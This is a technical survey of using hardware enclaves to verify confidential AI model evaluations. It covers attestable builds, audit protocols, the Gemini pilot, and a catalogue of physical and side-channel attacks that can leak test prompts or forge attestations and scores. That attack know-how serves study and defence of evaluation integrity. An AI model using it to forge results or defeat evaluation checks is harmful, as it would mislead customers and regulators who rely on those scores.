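The customer can see that a measurement matches the published value, but not whether the program counts blank answers as refusals. To check that, somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the measured program was built from it. Biderman and colleagues had this problem with their chat service, which ran on a virtual machine rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure uses closed-source code, so their users had to trust Microsoft even though the attestation was valid.

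Publishing the source code isn't enough, because whoever controls the compiler that turns it into a running program can change the result. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders compromised the server that built the company's software updates and added code to them, leaving no trace in the source code.

Reproducible builds address this by ensuring that the same source code always produces a bit-for-bit identical program. An auditor can then compile the code, work out the expected measurement and compare it with the one the enclave reports. This is hard to achieve because timestamps, file order and many other details can alter the output. Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The auditor also needs the source code, and a developer may not want to release the code that runs its model.

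Hugenroth and colleagues propose attestable builds, in which an enclave does the compiling. The process has these steps:

1. An enclave starts from a public image containing the compiler and a small supervising program.
2. The enclave downloads the source code and build instructions, and the supervising program records their hash, C.
3. The build runs in a sandbox, a restricted area inside the enclave, so that it can't alter the recorded hash.
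4. The supervising program receives the hash of the finished program, A.
5. The hardware signs the enclave's measurement together with C and A.
6. The signed statement goes into a public log that nobody can quietly edit.

The sandbox is needed because build instructions can run arbitrary code, including code that tries to replace C with the hash of something harmless.

In an evaluation, this would let an auditor read the developer's source code in private and publish its hash, C. The customer could then check, without seeing the code, that the enclave built program A from it. If A is the complete image for the evaluation enclave, the customer can also work out which measurement to expect.

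Hugenroth and colleagues tested the idea by building eleven pieces of software, including the Linux kernel, on Nitro Enclaves. The enclave took about 42 seconds to start. Building everything then took 1 hour 34 minutes, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes outside an enclave, or 2 hours 14 minutes with a stricter sandbox.

The customer still has to trust the image that did the compiling. That image was also built from source code, so it raises the same question. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first image with a reproducible build. They also suggest running one reproducible build in enclaves from several manufacturers. If all the results match, the customer needs only one manufacturer to be honest and doesn't have to know which.

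### What the hardware does not measure

In the systems Hugenroth and colleagues examined, the hardware's guarantees about what is running stop at boot. If an attacker later takes over the operating system through a bug, the measurement doesn't change. Designers therefore leave out anything the program doesn't need, such as remote login and tools for installing software.

The boot measurement can also miss settings that change what the program does. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by the security firm Trail of Bits that stressed this weakness. An operator that can change an unmeasured setting may be able to switch off a safety filter or alter a token limit without changing the measurement. Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in enclaves, puts a reference to its configuration file in the command that starts the operating system. The measurement covers that command,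 and the first program to run then enforces the file's contents.

The weights are the most important thing the measurement omits. They are usually too large to include in the boot image, so the measured program loads them afterwards and has to hash them itself, because the hardware doesn't do so automatically. In the running example, the program would recompute the commitment from the weights and the developer's random number, and stop if the result differed from 7f3a…c2.

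The operator controls the disk, so if the program reads the weights file once to hash it and again to load it, the operator can swap the file in between. To prevent this, the program should first copy the weights into protected memory, then hash and use that copy.

The hash also has to cover how the weights are arranged. The numbers 1 to 6 can fill a table with two rows of three or three rows of two. If the program hashes only the numbers, both tables get the same hash, although a model would compute different answers with them. If the program hashes 16-bit weights and then quantizes them to 4 bits, the hash identifies numbers that the model never used. The program should either hash the quantized weights or include the exact quantization method in what it measures.

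## Running evaluations inside enclaves

In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues designed a way to run evaluations inside enclaves and tried it on a small open model. Google DeepMind and its partners ran a similar process on a Gemini model the following year.

### The Attestable Audits protocols

Schnabl and colleagues use separate protocols to prepare the model, audit it and serve it to users. Each protocol runs in a fresh enclave and starts with an attestation of the enclave's measurement and public key. The developer and the auditor then encrypt their uploads with separate keys, so neither can read the other's.

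In an optional preparation step, the developer uploads its full model, M, and the enclave quantizes it into a smaller one, M_q. The enclave signs the hashes of both models and returns an encrypted M_q to the developer.

For the audit, the developer uploads M_q, and the auditor uploads its code, AC, and its data, AD. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so malicious code from either side can't alter the hashes. It outputs only an overall result, R, so malicious audit code could leak only as much of the weights as fits into R.

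For inference, an enclave downloads the earlier attestations and loads the developer's model. The enclave shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the audited model's. A user then sends an encrypted prompt and gets back an answer with a signed record. If the model should have refused to answer, the user can show the record to a regulator.

The three attestations bind the following values:

preparation: H(M), H(M_q)

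audit: H(M_q), H(AC + AD), R

inference: H(M_q), p, x, R

The enclaves post the first two to a public log and send the last to the user. All three contain H(M_q), so anyone who holds them can trace an answer back to the audit and the full model.

Schnabl and colleagues write that the audit attestation includes the result R, but their printed pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes R separately. If a program followed that pseudocode, the machine's operator could change 920 refusals to 960 as the result left the enclave, and the signature would still verify. An implementer therefore has to make sure that the attestation includes R. The temperature, seed and token limit also have no field of their own, so they have to be part of the audit code or the enclave's image.

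The design has six security goals:

| Goal | Meaning | How the design meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation identifies the weights and the model's code | Hashes of both |
| Audit verifiability | The result belongs to an approved version of the audit | Hash of the audit code and data |
| Confidentiality | The weights and the test stay secret | Encrypted uploads and encrypted memory |
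| Transparency | Anyone can inspect the audit environment | Public image, build scripts and log |
| Statelessness | No user's prompts remain for the next session | A new enclave for each session, with no permanent storage |
| Output verifiability | Users can tell that an answer came from the audited model | A signed record with each answer |

Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users may still be able to extract information about a model by sending it many prompts. They also suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. A verifier could then choose which manufacturer to trust for the score, but a flaw in any one enclave could expose the weights and the test.

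The inference protocol is further from practical use than the audit. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models after training, reports that Google's Vertex AI service doesn't offer Gemini inside an enclave and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such service for their models.

### What the prototype measured

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which can't use a GPU, so the protected model ran on CPUs. Because memory was limited, they used a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (documents to summarise) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic answers). For comparison, they also ran the 4-bit model outside an enclave and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

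| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Summary similarity to reference (0–1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

The enclave doesn't seem to have changed the scores. The group attributes the small differences among the first three columns to random sampling. On 500 questions, chance alone can easily move an accuracy near 50% by two points.

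The GPU model did better on MMLU and on summaries, which the group attributes to its higher precision and different context size (the amount of text it could read at once). The preparation step's attestation proves only how the enclave made M_q, not that M_q behaves like M. This is a problem for Schnabl and colleagues' claim that the attestation lets a developer convince others that an audit of M_q is a valid approximation for M. How closely the two models match may also differ from test to test. In the same experiment, for example, the toxicity rates were almost equal.

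Part of the MMLU gap may come from the evaluation code. The enclave model's accuracy rises from 51.4% to 57.4% if the code leaves out answers it couldn't read as A, B, C or D. As with the blank answers in the running example, a verifier needs to know which rule the code applied.

Schnabl and colleagues put the enclave's cost at 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. Judging by their prices, the second ratio seems to compare a CPU outside an enclave ($2.61) with the GPU ($0.12). The enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it ran on CPUs. It was only 10% slower than the same number of unprotected cores, but it cost more because the group had to rent eight cores to give the enclave four.

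At 1.84 tokens per second, the 1,000 answers in the running example would take almost 26 days if every one reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. A developer could easily afford the cost of about $240, but few would wait that long for a score on a model this small. The GPU would take under six hours and cost about $5. Schnabl and colleagues expected confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps fivefold. The later measurements on H100 and Blackwell chips showed much smaller slowdowns, from almost nothing to 39%.

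### The 2024 trial

The 2024 trial by OpenMined and staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute had already used a confidential GPU, an H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It ran GPT-2 on only five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. Each side also supplied a mock version of its model or dataset, with the same format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write the evaluation code without seeing the real one.

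The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with all the participants on a call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. Even for this small test, the participants spent the rest of the time writing the computation and agreeing on it.

The trial also revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator, which Bucknall and colleagues consider a significant limitation of the trial. Developers of commercial models often keep their architectures secret, so a real evaluation would have to hide some of the program as well as the weights.

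### The Gemini pilot

Google DeepMind's pilot, announced on August 27, 2026, consisted of two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small proprietary model. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on verifying AI systems, ran one with prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) ran the other with its own prompts.

| Party | What it contributed | What the enclave was meant to hide from it |
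|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The weights and the code that runs them | The prompts and the answers |
| AVERI | Encrypted the MLCommons prompts and graded the answers | The weights |
| MLCommons | Unused prompts from its AILuminate safety benchmark | The weights |
| Singapore AISI | Prompts meant to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context | The weights |
| OpenMined | PySyft, the software that coordinated the process | The weights and the prompts |
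| Google Cloud | The machine and the attestation service | The prompts and the answers |

The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The machine had Intel TDX and one H100.

In *Double Blind Evals*, the joint technical report, Trask and colleagues describe the general process:

1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
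2. Each party asks for a signed measurement of the software and checks it.
3. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a mock model or test for the other to work with.
4. Each party uploads its real assets and code over an encrypted connection, with secret parts of the code blacked out.
5. Each party reads what it can of the other's code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the code once both have approved, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

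In the fifth step, the evaluator has to approve code it can't fully read. OpenMined's software makes this possible by checking that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. These functions are ordinary operations, such as adding two matrices, and none of them can send data over a network. The evaluator learns that the hidden code can't leak the evaluator's prompts, but not how the developer arranged the operations.

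The evaluator learns less about the score from this check, because hidden code built from approved operations could still make the tested model more cautious than the one the developer sells. To rule that out, the evaluator needs both a commitment to the weights and the hash of a model program that somebody has inspected.

The pilot didn't fully apply the check because Google's code for running Gemini uses proprietary functions, and replacing them with open-source ones was too much engineering work for the project. As a result, AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code, which it knew in advance and accepted. Google's model server did at least exchange data with the other software through a local socket, a connection between programs on the same machine.

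Trask and colleagues report that two organisations used an enclave to test a proprietary model on a closed benchmark, but they give no scores. They say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, no longer computing overhead. Newer models with trillions of parameters would also need many connected GPUs, which the group has not yet tried.

The pilot was mainly about keeping secrets, so it would not have met all the needs of the customer in the running example. Trask and colleagues describe signing a hash of the software, but they mention no public commitment to the weights that a customer could later compare with another model. AVERI's staff also graded the answers themselves, outside the enclave. The enclave can't attest to their judgements, so the customer would have to trust AVERI's score.

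### Google as developer and cloud operator

In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the cloud operator had an obvious interest in the test.

This would matter less in Trask and colleagues' design, where every participant checks the chip maker's signature itself and compares the measurement with a value that anyone can reproduce from public source code. Google could then read the prompts only with help from Intel or NVIDIA, or by breaking their chips' security.

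The pilot fell short of this design. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge increases the trust placed in Google. AVERI also couldn't rebuild the operating system to check its measurement, because each build uses private signing keys and nobody outside Google can produce an identical copy. Google does publish the source code and the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated its build process.

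These gaps weaken the guarantee. Google might have been able to read the prompts without a chip maker's help, either by vouching for an altered system or by hiding something in the code that AVERI couldn't inspect. The risk fell almost entirely on the evaluators, since Google's weights stayed in its own cloud.

The pilot still protected the prompts better than an ordinary test through the developer's service, because somebody at Google would have had to tamper with the system deliberately to get them. That makes an accidental leak much less likely. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it tested. A government that suspects deliberate cheating would need stronger protection against tampering.

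Evaluators could reduce their dependence on Google by checking Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures directly. They could also ask for a different host, as in the 2024 trial, where Microsoft ran the cloud and had no stake in the model or the test. Google would then have to send Gemini's weights to a competitor's data centre and rely on the enclave to protect them.

### Combining attested steps

Schnabl and colleagues designed their own process, and so did the pilot's partners. When the parties, files or trust assumptions change, the designers of such a process have to establish again why anyone should believe the result. *Cove*, a framework presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses this repeated work by providing attested computations that users can combine into longer workflows.

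If a third company owned the grading model in the running example and wouldn't reveal its weights, the evaluation could use two enclaves. The first runs the developer's model on the 1,000 prompts and signs the weight commitment, the hash of the prompts and the hash of the answers, h_A. It encrypts the answers so that only the second enclave can read them. The second checks the first one's attestation, confirms that the answers hash to h_A, runs the grader, and signs the grader's hash, h_A and the score of 0.96. If both attestations contain the same h_A, a verifier can conclude that the grader scored the answers the developer's model gave.

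Cove describes three uses: benchmarks with confidential data, model services with attested evidence of capability, and checks in which two sides verify each other's models. It includes a published implementation for Intel TDX and demonstrates the benchmark workflow from start to finish. Combining steps still requires trusting each one, because if somebody breaks the first enclave, the second will grade forged answers as if they were real.

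### An open model as the auditor

Some researchers propose putting an open-weight language model in the enclave as the auditor. Both sides agree on the model, its instructions and what it may output, then send in their private material. The model reads everything, and only the agreed output leaves the enclave.

An auditor model running inside an enclave could answer questions that a benchmark can't. For example, a customer might want to know whether the developer trained its model on the 1,000 test prompts. A simple program could search the training data for exact copies, but it would miss reworded prompts. The auditor model could look for close paraphrases and return only yes or no. Even if the auditor misbehaved, each run would reveal at most one bit of information about the developer's data.

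If the auditor model's weights are open, both sides can examine it beforehand, but the developer can also practise against it. On its own computers, the developer could try different hidden instructions until it found one that made the auditor answer no, then plant that text in the training data. A closed auditor would be harder to practise against, but somebody would have to vouch for it. The auditor can also make mistakes, so developers need a way to appeal wrong answers, perhaps by submitting more evidence to the same enclave. The attestation proves only that the agreed model gave the answer, so a developer that left incriminating files out of its upload would still pass.

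### Would a contract be enough?

Sceptics can argue that enclaves are unnecessary if a developer and an evaluator it trusts sign a contract. Isaac and colleagues themselves write that contracts and promises not to log prompts have long kept outside tests confidential. Key AI companies have also committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

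A trusted evaluator can also search for unexpected behaviour by changing the test after every answer, which would be cumbersome in an enclave if each change needed another round of code review. Secrecy, too, can limit what an evaluation finds. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying, after an early outside audit of one of its models, that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their methods.

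But even with a contract, the evaluator has to take the developer's word. Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers offer customers a "zero data retention" option, but it isn't clear whether this applies to outside evaluations or whether anyone could verify it. If a prompt enters a training set by accident, both sides may believe that nobody broke the agreement. Evaluators also have little power to demand better terms, because developers take part voluntarily and can withdraw.

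A contract may well be enough for a single evaluation between two organisations that know each other well. But the customer in the running example hasn't signed that contract and would have to trust both organisations. An enclave would give the customer something it can check itself. Enclaves don't replace contracts, as the pilot's own legal work shows, but they reduce how much depends on them.

### Was the pilot double-blind?

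In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors treating them know who is getting the drug and who a placebo, which is meant to keep their expectations from affecting the result. AVERI's staff knew they were grading Gemini, so the pilot wasn't double-blind by this definition. Their opinion of Google could have influenced how they judged borderline answers.

The pilot's partners use the term differently, to mean that the evaluator can't see the weights and the developer can't see the prompts. Trask and colleagues also call this "mutual secrecy", which is clearer. The name doesn't affect the protection, but readers who know the term from medicine could think the graders were blinded too.

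An enclave could help to blind evaluators to which company's model they are grading. It could run several companies' models on the same prompts, label the answers at random and reveal the names only after the evaluators have submitted their grades. This wouldn't always work, since an answer may name the model's maker or have a recognisable style.

It is harder to hide from the developer that a test is taking place. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars detected the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and ran cleaner until it ended. An AI developer usually doesn't need to detect the test, because it knows when evaluators are testing its model and controls the model throughout. In the pilot, the enclave kept Google from reading the prompts, but Google supplied the weights for the test and could choose which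 version of the model to send.

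## Physical and side-channel attacks on CPU and GPU enclaves

A developer that runs an evaluation on its own servers can open the case, replace the memory and install any hypervisor. Chip makers designed enclaves mainly to keep out a cloud company's software and staff, and relied on the building's owner to guard the hardware. In an evaluation, that owner may be the party that wants a good score. Gloria Z likewise assumes that the audited side of an AI treaty has physical access to the chips.

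### Leaked memory and forged attestations

An attack can expose an enclave's memory or give the attacker a key that signs attestations. Suppose the developer's model really refuses only 920 of the 1,000 prompts. If the developer reads the memory of an enclave on its own server, it learns the prompts. The score for this run is still 920, but the developer can train its next model to refuse those prompts, so the evaluator has to write new ones. If somebody else owns the server, they could copy the developer's weights.

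With a stolen attestation key, the developer can forge a result without running anything. It can write a report with the measurement of the agreed evaluation code, the commitment 7f3a…c2 and a score of 0.96, then sign it. The report passes all the verifier's checks because the key belongs to a genuine chip, which doesn't have to be in the machine that supposedly ran the test.

A stolen attestation key also puts the evaluator's secrets at risk, because the evaluator sends its prompts after checking the attestation, and a forged one can trick it into encrypting them for the developer. A memory leak leads to forgery only if the attestation key passes through memory that the attacker can read. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), a proposal for proving who manages a machine, the key does pass through such memory in TDX and in SGX, Intel's older type of enclave. AMD processors instead sign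 their reports in a separate security processor.

Some attacks also let the attacker write to the enclave's memory. The developer could then change 920 to 960 just before the program passes the result to the hardware, and the hardware would sign the altered result.

### Devices on the memory bus

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, where it can copy or redirect the data going past. The data is encrypted, but server chips from Intel and AMD encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext until the key changes. If the evaluation code writes 1 at some address for each refusal and 0 for any other answer, someone using an interposer sees only two ciphertexts there. They can't decrypt either one, but if they know whether one of the answers was a refusal, they can tell which ciphertext means a refusal.

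In *Poster*, a summary of their TEE.fail attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe building an interposer from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. On a fully updated Intel machine, they extracted the key that certifies attestation keys, which let them sign any TDX report they liked. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys, though not AMD's attestation keys, from an encryption library running inside a confidential virtual machine. An evaluation program keeps its own private key in the same kind of memory, and anyone who extracted that key could decrypt the prompts sent to the program.

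An article quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says that TEE.fail takes three minutes and requires control of the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. A developer that owns the server already has that control.

Two other interposer attacks had come out shortly before, both on servers with the older DDR4 memory. WireTap, by several of the same researchers, observes ciphertext, as TEE.fail does. Battering RAM, from a separate team, uses aliasing, which redirects addresses so that two of them lead to the same place in memory. According to Intel (2025), this gave the team read and write access to SGX-protected memory. KU Leuven, where some of the team work, puts the cost of the device below 50 euros. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a cost range of $50 to $1,000 for the two attacks.

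BadRAM, an earlier aliasing attack, needed no interposer. It changed the record that a memory module stores of its own size, so that the module reported twice its real capacity. The extra addresses then led to memory that was already in use. The attack broke SEV-SNP's attestation and required access to the module only once. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) puts the total cost at about $10. Intel and AMD systems now check for aliases, but Battering RAM evades a check at startup by creating its aliases later.

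### Side channels open to the hypervisor

On many AMD processors, the hypervisor can read an enclave's ciphertext without any added device and look for repeated patterns. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights this way. AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, but TEE.fail bypassed this by reading the ciphertext from the bus.

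The hypervisor can also learn about a program from how it uses the processor's caches and how long its operations take. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a paper by researchers at the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google, who argue that a malicious cloud host can infer sensitive data from these signals. Intel says software in the enclave can prevent this by following the company's security guidelines. Secret data leaks when it determines which memory addresses a program uses. Language models may be hard to protect because a tokenizer looks up pieces of the prompt in a table, so the addresses it reads depend on the text.

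Even a partial leak could matter. A few words may be enough to identify a prompt that the evaluator took from a public collection.

A similar attack, T-Time, requires full control of the host, a modified hypervisor and a way to find the target program's code in memory. Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* (2025) concludes that the company's products are not directly affected because they run with cloud providers the company trusts. An evaluator can't rely on the same reasoning when the test runs on the developer's own server.

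### Malicious hypervisors and induced faults

The hypervisor still configures much of the machine, and several attacks on AMD's enclaves exploit this. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) redirected messages between parts of the chip so that the security processor set up the system incorrectly. The attacker could then read and write the victim's memory and forge attestation reports. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the same processor write values chosen by the attacker. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) corrupted the stack pointer, which tells a program where its current working data is. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, the hypervisor could do this by changing an undocumented setting. AMD has released a fix.

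In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret from which an EPYC Milan chip derives its attestation keys. Milan is AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs control of the host's software and of the firmware stored on its motherboard, which any owner of the machine has.

Fault injection makes a chip miscalculate at a chosen moment, usually by disturbing its power supply. Shen and Qin describe a 2021 attack in which researchers used voltage faults to bypass a signature check on AMD's security processor. They loaded their own firmware and could extract the secrets behind the attestation keys on Zen 1 to Zen 3 processors. Fault injection usually involves opening the server's case, but the PlunderVolt attack caused similar errors on Intel chips through a software voltage control. Gloria Z says this flaw was patchable.

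In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed another physical attack, which could let an attacker run their own code on the security processor. The bulletin doesn't name the technique. AMD considers the attack outside its threat model, meaning the attacks it commits to resisting, but released a fix.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

Repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to cause such flips on an NVIDIA GPU, an RTX A6000. By flipping a single bit, they cut the accuracy of another user's model from 80% to 0.1%. They recommended error-correcting memory as a defence, although it can slow the A6000 by up to 10%.

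*GPUBreach* (2026) used bit flips to alter the tables that control which parts of GPU memory a program may use. A malicious program could then read or change another user's data. The attack assumed that error correction was off, but *GPUThor* (2026) showed that turning it on isn't enough, because it can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but three can go unnoticed. Tests on four workstation cards produced 387 double flips and two triple flips. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA issued a security notice on August 21.

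None of these papers reports an attack on a confidential GPU. *GPUBreach* cites an NVIDIA notice suggesting that Hopper and Blackwell chips may be vulnerable to Rowhammer, but the attacker would also need to run a program on the same GPU. That would be difficult if the evaluation had the GPU to itself.

If an attacker flipped a bit in the weights after the program had hashed them, the tested model would no longer match the commitment. A rival could use this to ruin a score. Raising a score from 920 to 960 would be much harder, because most random damage makes a model worse at everything.

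| Attack | What the attacker needs | Equipment | Chips affected | Main danger | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Access to memory slots | Up to $1,000 | Intel, DDR4 memory | Forged attestation | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Access to memory slots | Under €50 | Intel and AMD, DDR4 memory | Leak, tampering, forged attestation | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Access to memory slots, control of the kernel | Under $1,000 | Recent Intel and AMD, DDR5 memory | Leak; forged attestation on Intel | Both: out of scope |
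| BadRAM | One-time access to a memory module | About $10 | AMD | Forged attestation | Check for aliases |
| TDXRay, T-Time | Control of the host's software | None | Intel TDX | Leak | Intel on TDXRay: protect the program |
| Voltage faults (2021) | An opened server | Voltage control | AMD Zen 1–3 | Forged attestation | Outside the usual threat model |
| FABRICKED | Control of the host's software | None | AMD | Leak, tampering, forged attestation | Firmware update |
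| StackWarp | Control of the hypervisor | None | AMD Zen | Tampering | AMD: fix released |
| Root secret theft | Control of the host's software and firmware | None | AMD EPYC Milan | Forged attestation | AMD: no action needed |
| GPUHammer, GPUThor | A program on the same GPU | None | NVIDIA workstation cards | Tampering | Error correction; new notice in 2026 |

### Why chip makers exclude physical attacks

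After the TEE.fail attack, Intel repeated that such attacks are out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025), and AMD announced that it had no plans to release a fix (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Both companies also exclude side channels and fault injection, according to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025).

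Part of the reason is memory size. To stop ciphertexts from repeating, the processor has to mix in a value that changes with every write, and keeping track of those values takes time and space. Intel's version of SGX for personal computers did this, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, according to Chuang and colleagues. Intel dropped the protection in the server version, which supports up to a terabyte. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes, so the change that made room for language models also exposed them to these attacks. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update.

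The exclusion makes sense for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, which guards its buildings and has little reason to steal from its customers. Chuang and colleagues object that many services now use enclaves so that nobody has to trust the operator. Research on AI attestation often makes the same exclusion. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large generative models, puts interposers and swapped GPUs out of scope. An evaluator using it on a developer's own hardware would have to add physical protection.

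Enclaves still make cheating harder for such a developer. An employee who could otherwise type in an invented score would have to attack the hardware and keep quiet about it, which may deter a single employee. But a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a model can easily afford $1,000, so the customer shouldn't count on an enclave to stop a developer that has decided to cheat.

*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review that Google hired NCC Group to carry out, reached a similar conclusion about a Google service that processes phone users' data. NCC Group found strong protection against rogue employees, but Google "as a whole organization" could still expose the data. The firm considers this unavoidable because Google designs the AI chips, and whoever designs a chip can build in a way to extract data. A developer that tests a model on chips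 of its own design would leave the customer in the same position.

### What a broken CPU enclave does to GPU attestation

Chuang and colleagues used TEE.fail to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads without enclave protection. They presented an attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own.

This attack worked because the outside verifier relies on the program in the virtual machine to check the GPU. If an attacker can forge the processor's report, the verifier can't be sure that program exists. A fresh nonce doesn't fix this, since the attacker could forward it to a genuine GPU elsewhere. The GPU's own report doesn't fix it either, because it doesn't identify the model.

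In the running example, the developer could combine a forged TDX report showing a score of 0.96 with a genuine attestation from an H100 that had never held the weights. NVIDIA's signature on that attestation would still be valid.

A memory leak on the CPU side is also enough to expose the GPU's data. The virtual machine holds keys for the encrypted connection to the GPU, so anyone who extracts them could decrypt the weights and prompts in transit.

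### Revoked keys and updated firmware

A manufacturer can revoke a chip's certificate if somebody steals the chip's key, but it has to learn of the theft first, and revocation takes time. A developer that extracts a key from its own server has no reason to report the theft. The Intel machine in the TEE.fail experiment had the status "UpToDate", so its attestation gave no sign that the machine was compromised.

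Revocation also raises doubts about earlier results, because a forger can backdate a report. A public log of when each attestation appeared would let customers keep relying on reports logged before the theft, if investigators could date it.

Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but an attacker might reinstall the old version and claim to have the new one. AMD's attestation keys are meant to prevent this. The processor starts with a root secret, s₂₅₅, and hashes it repeatedly:

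sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware version v receives a secret derived from s_v. Version 9 can compute version 8's secret by hashing once more, but version 8 can't compute version 9's because that would require reversing the hash. A machine running old firmware therefore can't sign as an updated one.

Shen and Qin's attack breaks this protection on Milan because anyone who has s₂₅₅ can compute the secret for every version. AMD replied that no action was necessary, since the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That answer is unconvincing because the chain is meant to stop a flaw in old firmware from compromising newer versions, and the startup code containing the original flaw is permanently built into the chip. A cautious verifier should reject attestations from Milan processors unless it has other reasons to trust the machine.

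Updates work better against attacks such as StackWarp, provided the verifier checks that they are installed. AMD's fix for the physical attack disclosed in August sets a separate "platform info" bit. On Milan, the update did not change the boot loader's version number, so a verifier that checked only that number could not tell whether the machine had the fix.

### Neutral hosts and sealed machines

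An attestation identifies a genuine chip but doesn't show who can open the server. A verifier can limit who has that access by accepting only chips in listed machines at known sites. A report signed with a stolen key still carries the permanent identifier of the chip the key came from, so a developer couldn't use a key from a server in its own laboratory to impersonate a server on the list.

Several organisations have proposed ways to create such lists:

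- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a statement covering its machines.
- AMD can give a registered cloud company its own type of attestation key.
- Proof of Cloud, an alliance of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. New entries need evidence, such as a visit by members, and a majority vote.
- Sakurai's system lets any organisation issue certificates for its chips, whether they come from Intel, AMD or Arm. Checking one adds about five milliseconds.

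These methods show who controls a machine but don't stop that party from attacking it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. If the developer is also the host, a certificate only confirms that the developer controls the machine and so could have cheated. The customer needs a host with no stake in the score, and the developer has to send its weights to that host and trust its physical security.

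A developer that supplies the server could extract its attestation key before delivery. It could then forge reports in the server's name, even though the server is at a neutral site and on the approved list. To prevent this, the host should buy the processors itself or reset their identities before use. Intel allows such a reset for SGX.

A developer that won't let its weights leave the building could put the server in a tamper-evident enclosure. A neutral party would inspect the hardware, seal it and return later to check the seal. Occasional inspections of an unsealed server would prove little, because the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes. The seal has to stay intact for as long as the verifier accepts reports from that chip, because a key stolen after the evaluation could sign a backdated result. Seals don't stop software attacks such as Shen and Qin's, which changed the firmware through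 the server's remote-management system.

### Repeating a run on several vendors' hardware

If the evaluator repeats the run on enclaves from several manufacturers and accepts the score only when all the results agree, a forger has to break all the enclaves. But each enclave needs the weights and the prompts, so an attacker can steal those by breaking any one of them.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking any given vendor's enclave, independently of the others. With n vendors, the chances are:

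forged result: 0.1ⁿ

leaked secrets: 1 − 0.9ⁿ

With one vendor, the chance of a forged result and the chance of a leak are both 10%. With three vendors, the chance of a forged result falls to 0.1%, but the chance of a leak rises to about 27%.

In practice, vendors' weaknesses are not independent. TEE.fail works on both Intel and AMD because they encrypt memory in similar ways, although it yielded attestation keys only on Intel. Servers with either processor may also use the same NVIDIA GPUs and so share any weaknesses in them. A developer that owns all the machines can attack each in turn, so the runs should also take place at different hosts. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, and Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors based in one country is probably unacceptable for a treaty.

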